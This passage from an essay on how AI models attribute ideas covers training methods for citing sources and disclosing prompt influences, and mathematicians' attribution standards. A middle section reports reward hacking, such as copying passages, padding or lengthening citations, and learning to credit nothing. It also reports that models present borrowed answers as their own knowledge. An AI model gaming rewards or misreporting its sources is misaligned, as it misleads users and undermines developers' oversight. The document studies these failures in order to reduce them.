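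The model trained with Active Indexing also did more than guess titles that sounded right. In a separate test on the fictional documents, ranking titles by similarity to the question and answer placed the correct one 208th out of 6,822 on average. The model's precision was still about 40 percent on the questions where similarity helped least.

Another test compared memorising a title with using it. After training repeatedly on documents that ended with their titles, a model could name the title 75 percent of the time when it saw the full document, but 6 percent of the time when it saw just a question and its own answer. With Active Indexing, the figures were 95 and 54 percent. So a model that had memorised the first page of the 2023 clustering paper could still fail to connect the method with its authors unless it had practised making that connection.

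About two-thirds of the citations were still wrong by the benchmark's standard, although some may point to other documents that support the answer. Precision kept rising as Huang and colleagues added synthetic text, and larger models generally did better. But their collection had about 390 million word fragments, and the training data for the largest OLMo models has 4.6 trillion, roughly 12,000 times as many. Adding seven times that amount of synthetic text would mean generating more than 30 trillion fragments. Khalifa and colleagues suggest treating only selected sources this way, such as Wikipedia, but research papers would be a better place to start if the aim is to give credit.

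A correct title doesn't prove that the model learned the fact from that document. It almost certainly did for the fictional documents, but many of the Wikipedia facts had probably appeared elsewhere in its earlier training data.

### Reporting what influenced an answer

Zhou and colleagues trained models to report whether information in the prompt had changed their answer. Their method, CREDIT, needs no human labels:

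1. The model answers a question that comes with a suggested answer. It ends with a line that names any supplied information its answer depended on, or says "none".
2. Four reruns without the suggestion show whether it influenced the answer.
3. A program replaces the last line and leaves the reasoning and answer alone. If the suggestion was influential, the new line names it and adds, "I would not have given this answer without it." If it wasn't, the line says "none".
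4. The model trains on the corrected responses.

The suggestions came from a user, a retrieved passage, a search tool or another AI. This produced 27,498 training examples for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights.

The table compares two Qwen models, before and after training, with three of the eleven commercial models that Zhou and colleagues tested in early October 2026. All of them answered the same 1,708 questions with suggestions from users. A model that guesses has a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

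| Model | Credited influential suggestions | Credited suggestions with no influence | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B, before training | 56% | 19% | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-14B, after training | 74% | 12% | 0.81 |

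Claude Opus 5.5 was told to name what its answer depended on, but it still left out nine of every ten suggestions that had decided the answer. GPT-5.5 gave credit much more often, but it also credited nearly a quarter of the suggestions that made no difference. The small trained models did better than all the commercial models, which had no such training. This suggests that developers could improve the commercial models considerably, but it doesn't mean that small models are naturally more honest.

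Several comparisons suggest that the corrected last lines caused the improvement. On a smaller test set, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. Training with the same lines shuffled among the examples resulted in an accuracy of 0.50, so learning the format wasn't enough. The untrained model reached 0.51 when told to name only information that had changed its answer.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a version to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning. It reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer. A developer who wants readers to see the credit apparently has to train the model to give it in the final answer.

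The trained models seem to do more than credit a suggestion whenever their answer agrees with it. That rule does well when suggestions are wrong, because a model seldom gives the suggested wrong answer on its own, but badly when they are right, because the model may have known the answer anyway. When Zhou and colleagues looked only at answers that agreed with the suggestion, where the rule can't do better than chance, the trained models in the table scored 0.74 and 0.75 on the large question set.

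The models may have learned which questions are hard for them, rather than how they reached a given answer. A simple classifier that saw only the question and the suggestion could predict fairly well whether the suggestion influenced the answer, and adding the model's statement improved its predictions. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the model can observe its own workings. An accurate estimate of influence is still useful to a user who wants to know whether the model's answer is independent of the suggestion, however the model arrives at that estimate.

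### How far the skill transfers

Zhou and colleagues then supplied answers in ways that the models had not seen in training. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.75 when the answer was in the question's metadata, and from 0.68 to 0.79 when a user claimed to be an expert. These gains shrank to 0.04 and 0.08 when the researchers worded the information differently. Balanced accuracy barely rose when the answer was in the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a business gives a chatbot.

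The variety of training examples matters a lot. A version trained only on users' suggestions got worse at crediting search tools, with its score falling from 0.72 to 0.53. It had learned to credit either the user or nobody. A model that learned to credit only documents might likewise fail to credit a colleague whose advice appeared in the chatbot owner's meeting notes.

Prompts with two conflicting suggestions were also difficult. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on these prompts from 0.64 to 0.75, but when the influential suggestion was another AI's answer, the trained Qwen models credited it less than 10 percent of the time.

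The trained model still makes some of the errors that the training was meant to prevent. Asked four times without help, Qwen3-8B said each time that Patrick Duffy played Bobby Ewing in *Dallas*. When a user suggested J.R. Ewing, the trained model adopted that wrong answer and reported that it hadn't relied on anything. Annotators examined 50 failures to credit a source, and in 32 of them the model similarly presented the borrowed answer as its own knowledge. They also examined 50 false attributions, and in 48 of them the model credited information that agreed with its answer but that it hadn't needed.

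Zhou and colleagues haven't tried the training on models with more than 14 billion weights, or on open-ended answers such as research proposals.

### How models can game the rewards

Reinforcement learning favours whatever raises the score, including shortcuts the developer didn't intend. When a model is rewarded for claims that its sources support, one shortcut is to copy a passage and cite it. Shao and colleagues mention this problem, and their system can add a criterion that penalises copying when it appears in the model's attempts. The instructions to *DEEPRUBRIC*'s judge seem to encourage copying. They define a claim as fully supported when "most information" in it comes from the source, and add that the two texts should be "almost identical". A model trained on this reward could learn to stay close to its sources' wording, which is unlikely to introduce errors but encourages verbatim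 plagiarism unless the model uses quotation marks.

Another shortcut is to add decorative citations. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) limits a paragraph to 12 citations and gives it a precision score of zero if any of them is invented. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews and replies to them, penalises a text with more than 3.5 citations per source. These limits prevent the most extreme cases, but a paragraph citing three real sources that the model never used would pass both. To catch such citations, a developer has to test whether each source influenced what the model wrote.

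A model rewarded for citing the text that influenced its statements can raise its score by citing too much. If it cites all the text in its prompt, "everything else" in Chuang and colleagues' formula is empty, and the reward is large for any statement that depended on the text at all. So they excluded most citations longer than 384 word fragments. They also noticed that the highest-scoring citations tended to be slightly longer than the originals, so before training they added random nearby sentences to the shorter originals to keep the model from succeeding just by citing more. On one set of questions, precision was 77.9 percent before training, 82.3 percent after training with this step, and 62.9 percent after training without it.

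The guard stopped working when Chuang and colleagues used 8,000 training examples instead of 2,000. The average citation became nearly twice as long, and almost all of the improvement on those questions disappeared.

If a developer rewards a model only for disclosing influences, it can get full marks by crediting everything. Penalising false attributions prevents that, but can let the model score well by crediting nothing. Zhou and colleagues found this when they used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 whenever the model's report matched the measured influence. The suggestions had no influence in about 79 percent of the attempts, so a model that never credited anyone would average a reward of about 0.79. After this training, Qwen3-8B credited 2 percent of influential suggestions.

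The model could also earn the reward by ignoring the suggestion and correctly reporting "none". Its answers became more accurate during training, so this may have happened. Ignoring the suggestion is good for accuracy, but it doesn't teach the model to give credit.

This experiment used a simplified version of a method by Yeoktatt Cheah and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues draw no conclusion about the original. The simplified version omits three features that look like sensible safeguards. Cheah and colleagues balance the influential and non-influential cases, train only the explanation while keeping the decision fixed, and measure influence once, before training. CREDIT similarly leaves the answer unchanged, includes at most two non-influential examples for each influential one, and measures influence before training.

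### Ideas and unknown origins

CREDIT covers only information in the prompt, so a model that had memorised the clustering method would still learn to write "none". Zhou and colleagues warn that a user may take "none" as proof that the model answered from its own knowledge. If the answer is a research idea, the user might even conclude that the model invented it. A better line would be "nothing you gave me, but I may have learned this from published work".

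Choi and colleagues' reward discourages that kind of honesty because a model that declines to choose a paper earns the same as one that chooses wrongly. A guess with a 5 percent chance of being right is therefore always worth making. A developer could change this by giving 1 for the right source, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of c for a wrong source. If the model has a probability p of being right, naming a source then pays only when

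p > c ÷ (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1, the model should name a source only if it is more than 50 percent sure. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75 percent. A high penalty would make "I don't know" the safest reply to almost everything, so the developer would also have to check how often the model withholds a name it could have given.

The training examples could come from disguised papers like those Gupta and Pruthi created. A model would receive a disguised proposal and search for its source. In half the cases, the developer would remove the source from the search index, and the model's best reply would be that it found no source but the idea might still be old. These examples would train the model to recognise borrowed methods described in unfamiliar terms, which training on trivia questions can't do.

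The developer would also need examples of ideas with no particular source, or the model would learn to treat every idea as having one. Common knowledge would be easy to supply, but new ideas would be much harder, because failing to find an earlier source doesn't show that an idea is new.

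## What should be disclosed, and by whom?

A developer has to decide what an honest answer would tell the user before it can reward honest credit. A model that suggests the clustering method has no information about whether the chatbot owner will publish it, and no control over how its developer advertises a discovery. So users who publish and developers who announce discoveries also have a duty to give credit.

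### A standard for the model

Ideally, a model would state whether it had looked an idea up, remembered it or worked it out. Current systems can do only part of this. A log shows whether the system ran a search, but no record separates a method the model remembered from one it put together itself. A practicable standard would therefore ask for a little less:

1. The model states whether it searched. If it didn't, it writes "I haven't looked this up" and doesn't guess whether it remembered the idea or worked it out.
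2. If it knows of published work that contains the idea, it names the authors, however it arrived at the idea.
3. If a search finds nothing, it gives its search terms and warns that the idea may exist under another name. It never turns "I found nothing" into "this is new".

Mathematicians already want AI companies to follow the second rule. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), recommends citing the papers that first introduced an idea, even if a model discovered it independently.

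The standard matters when an answer depends on a specific method or finding, and most of all when the user has asked for something new, but it needn't cover every sentence.

### What the standard would cost

Disclosing sources would make answers longer. "Lin, Trivedi and Sun published this method in 2023. I'm recalling this and haven't checked it" is 16 words, about 5 percent of a 300-word answer. Ten such notes would take up more than half the answer. A model could credit the main idea separately and cover the routine steps in one sentence.

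Asking for names could also produce more false ones, since Zhong and colleagues found that models seldom correctly identify who wrote rarely cited papers. A model with a search tool should confirm a name before giving it. A model that can't confirm who wrote an obscure work should admit that it doesn't know. Noting that a name is unchecked gives only partial protection, since many users will copy the name without checking it either.

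The standard would probably help famous authors most, because models can name them. For an obscure author's idea, the answer would more often be "I don't know where this comes from", which is honest but does nothing for her reputation. Naser's audit supports this, since the real references that models produced were mostly to highly cited papers.

It is less clear whether this bias persists when models write full papers. In *Cited by AGI*, DePue finds that the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026 contain 16,576 references, about 23 per manuscript, to work by 9,399 people. Seven of the 19 most-cited authors have won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. But human mathematicians also cite Fields medallists a lot, so testing for this bias would require a comparison with human papers on the same problems.

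The ranking also reflects which problems OpenAI's model solved. Osamu Fujino is first with 120 citations, but they come from only 12 of the 372 results, while Terence Tao's 103 come from 36. OpenAI posted about two manuscripts per result, so one result's reliance on a person's work can be counted several times.

A model could reduce the bias by looking for the earliest paper that contains an idea instead of the most cited one. That may conflict with what readers need. After a summit of 32 mathematicians in October, Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommended that papers using a result cite whatever will help the reader most. For the clustering method, that might be a tutorial, and Lin, Trivedi and Sun would lose the credit. The summit's participants also want to reaffirm norms of attribution, so they presumably don't intend this. A model can name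 both sources and briefly say who invented the method and who explains it best.

No rule will define exactly where common knowledge begins. One workable test is whether the user would mislead people by presenting the idea as her own. Developers could ask several specialists which ideas in a sample of answers need a citation, and judge the model only on the ideas where the specialists agree. Borderline cases would remain, as they do for human authors.

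### Users who publish

Publication ethics bodies put the responsibility on people. In 2023 the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, said that an AI tool can't be an author and that human authors are fully responsible for the parts of a manuscript it produced. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors also expects authors to disclose their use of AI and to be able to assert that AI-generated text contains no plagiarism. Under these rules, the chatbot owner is responsible if she publishes the clustering method as new, even if the model never mentioned Lin, Trivedi and Sun.

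The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) makes human authors alone responsible for complete and accurate citations. Because AI tools are known to be bad at attributing ideas, authors must make an active effort to find the sources behind a result. If they can't attribute it satisfactorily, they must say so in the paper. The declaration came from a working group that grew out of a 2025 conference in Leiden, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it.

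This is the published equivalent of "I don't know where this comes from". Authors could easily start pasting it into every paper, so journals should ask for details. The chatbot owner might write, "An AI model suggested the clustering step. We searched for methods that compare repeated answers and found no earlier source." A referee who knows the 2023 paper would then see where to add it.

Journals can't do this work for authors, because editors are already receiving more AI proofs than they can vet, according to Scientific American. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's publishing committee, told the magazine that the benefits of AI are getting small compared with "the huge mess around it". Journals should still correct the record quickly when an originator writes in, even if the author searched carefully and deserves no punishment, since the originator has lost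 the credit either way.

Opinions differ on whether to credit the AI as well. Alper, Barany and colleagues want credit and responsibility to stay with humans, whereas OpenAI said in August that claiming human authorship for a proof by an AI system would be misleading. A paper can satisfy both positions by describing what the model did and naming the people who take responsibility for it. Those people needn't claim to have had the idea. The Harvard summit's participants would still give them credit for other work, such as turning a verified AI proof into something people can read. They would also value a mathematician's independent proof or partial progress when it overlaps with an AI result, so people would lose less when a model produces their result first.

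### What mathematicians have asked of developers

Alper, Barany and colleagues published the Leiden Declaration on 2 June 2026, two months before the dispute over Astra's ten results. They warn that press releases and blog posts tend to undervalue the human work that made a result possible. They ask that collaborations between mathematicians and industry meet at least the standards mathematicians expect of their colleagues. They also want mathematical societies to protect authors from having their work used for training without consent.

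An announcement can credit earlier work in one sentence. After OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) took one sentence to explain that the proof follows a strategy closely related to one suggested by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. OpenAI's paper cites their work, but its announcement didn't name Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa, so most readers wouldn't have learned of them. The society celebrated the achievement, but wrote that questions of authorship and credit "will need to be resolved" and called the use of a model that outsiders can't access a major problem.

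The next day, 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published an open letter. Tao (2026) posted the text on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. In most of the letter, the medallists argue that companies race to solve famous problems, while mathematicians value these problems mainly as a way to gain understanding. They discuss credit only in one short passage and don't propose a rule. They write that solutions often appear in a rush, with no time for "citing relevant previous work of others", and that this raises severe questions about attribution and plagiarism.

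OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board, but they decided to set up AGMAI instead, an independent, unpaid group of nine. AGMAI published its recommendations on 29 September, after receiving more than 600 replies to a survey. It recommends that when nobody at a company understands a proof its model has produced, the company itself should search the literature for related ideas before leaving mathematicians to study the proof. AGMAI accepts that models may not yet match human standards of attribution, but it doesn't consider this an excuse for not trying.

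The group also wants companies to document how they came to use AI on each problem. OpenAI did this for Navier–Stokes by mentioning the rumour that prompted its effort. AGMAI's list is much less demanding than Mossel's four disclosures, since it includes prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning but not training data or weights.

Mathematicians who disagree about the medallists' letter can still agree on these rules. For example, Timothy Gowers belongs to AGMAI but didn't sign the letter, for a reason unrelated to citing earlier work. Gowers (2026) explains in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* that he didn't want to suggest that people who care most about solving problems have the wrong attitude to mathematics.

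### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI says it drew on AGMAI's advice for its October release. The table compares some of the recommendations with the changes in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did or promised |
|---|---|
| Search the literature and cite whoever introduced each idea | Set up protocols for paper revisions and citations, and promised better citations in future releases |
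| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, and is exploring alternatives |
| For each result, publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost | Published 10 reasoning summaries for 372 results, and estimates of computing use |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on attempted problems |
| Stop testing advanced problems on closed models | Plans to continue |

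This is progress since August, but it is weakest on credit. AGMAI wanted companies to search the literature before a release, and OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement whether it did. It could publish a short record of the search for each result, so that readers would know whether a missing name meant that nobody had looked.

In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics, a new group critical of the industry, called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It accused the company of ignoring AGMAI's central premise, that companies shouldn't test advanced problems on internal models. AGMAI did ask for that, but it also wrote that a company that already has significant results should release them responsibly as soon as possible,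 so the release itself was partly in line with its advice.

### Objections and replies

Strict rules about credit could delay useful results. Specialists would need a long time to trace every idea in 372 results, and in medicine a delay could lead to deaths. But a model can do much of the searching. OpenAI estimates that its average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, so an extra hour searching the literature would add about a third to that time. If human checking would take too long, the company could publish the result and state that the citations are incomplete.

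Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agrees with the medallists about rushed announcements but finds it ironic that they had no time to consult more widely on their letter. They did at least tell readers this, and a company in a hurry could be equally open about a literature search it hasn't finished.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, defends AI mathematics on other grounds in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood, so they can build on machine-generated proofs as well. That is a reasonable reply to worries about understanding, but it doesn't weaken the case for credit, because a mathematician who uses a theorem she hasn't fully understood still cites the person who proved it.

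A more worrying objection is that companies may ignore all this. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, writes that mathematicians never had any particular reason to expect corporations to share their aims. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) concedes that companies can disregard the group and will probably use its statements for publicity. He joined anyway, partly because mathematicians can't complain about poor scholarship if they refuse to explain how to do better. Public criticism did lead OpenAI to reword its "no progress" claim in August, but it works less well for omissions that nobody notices.

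Publishing the training data would have much greater drawbacks than improving citations. Competitors could benefit from the developer's work in collecting and filtering the data, and its release could infringe copyright or expose private information. It might also help people suing the developer, which would hurt the company but not necessarily the public. A developer could avoid some of these problems by letting outsiders check whether a particular paper is in the data without showing them the text, or by giving an independent auditor access.

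But giving credit seldom requires any of this, because a literature search is usually enough to find out who published an idea first. The developer's records matter when it claims its model reached an idea independently. If it doesn't want to share those records with anyone, it can drop the claim and still cite the earlier work.
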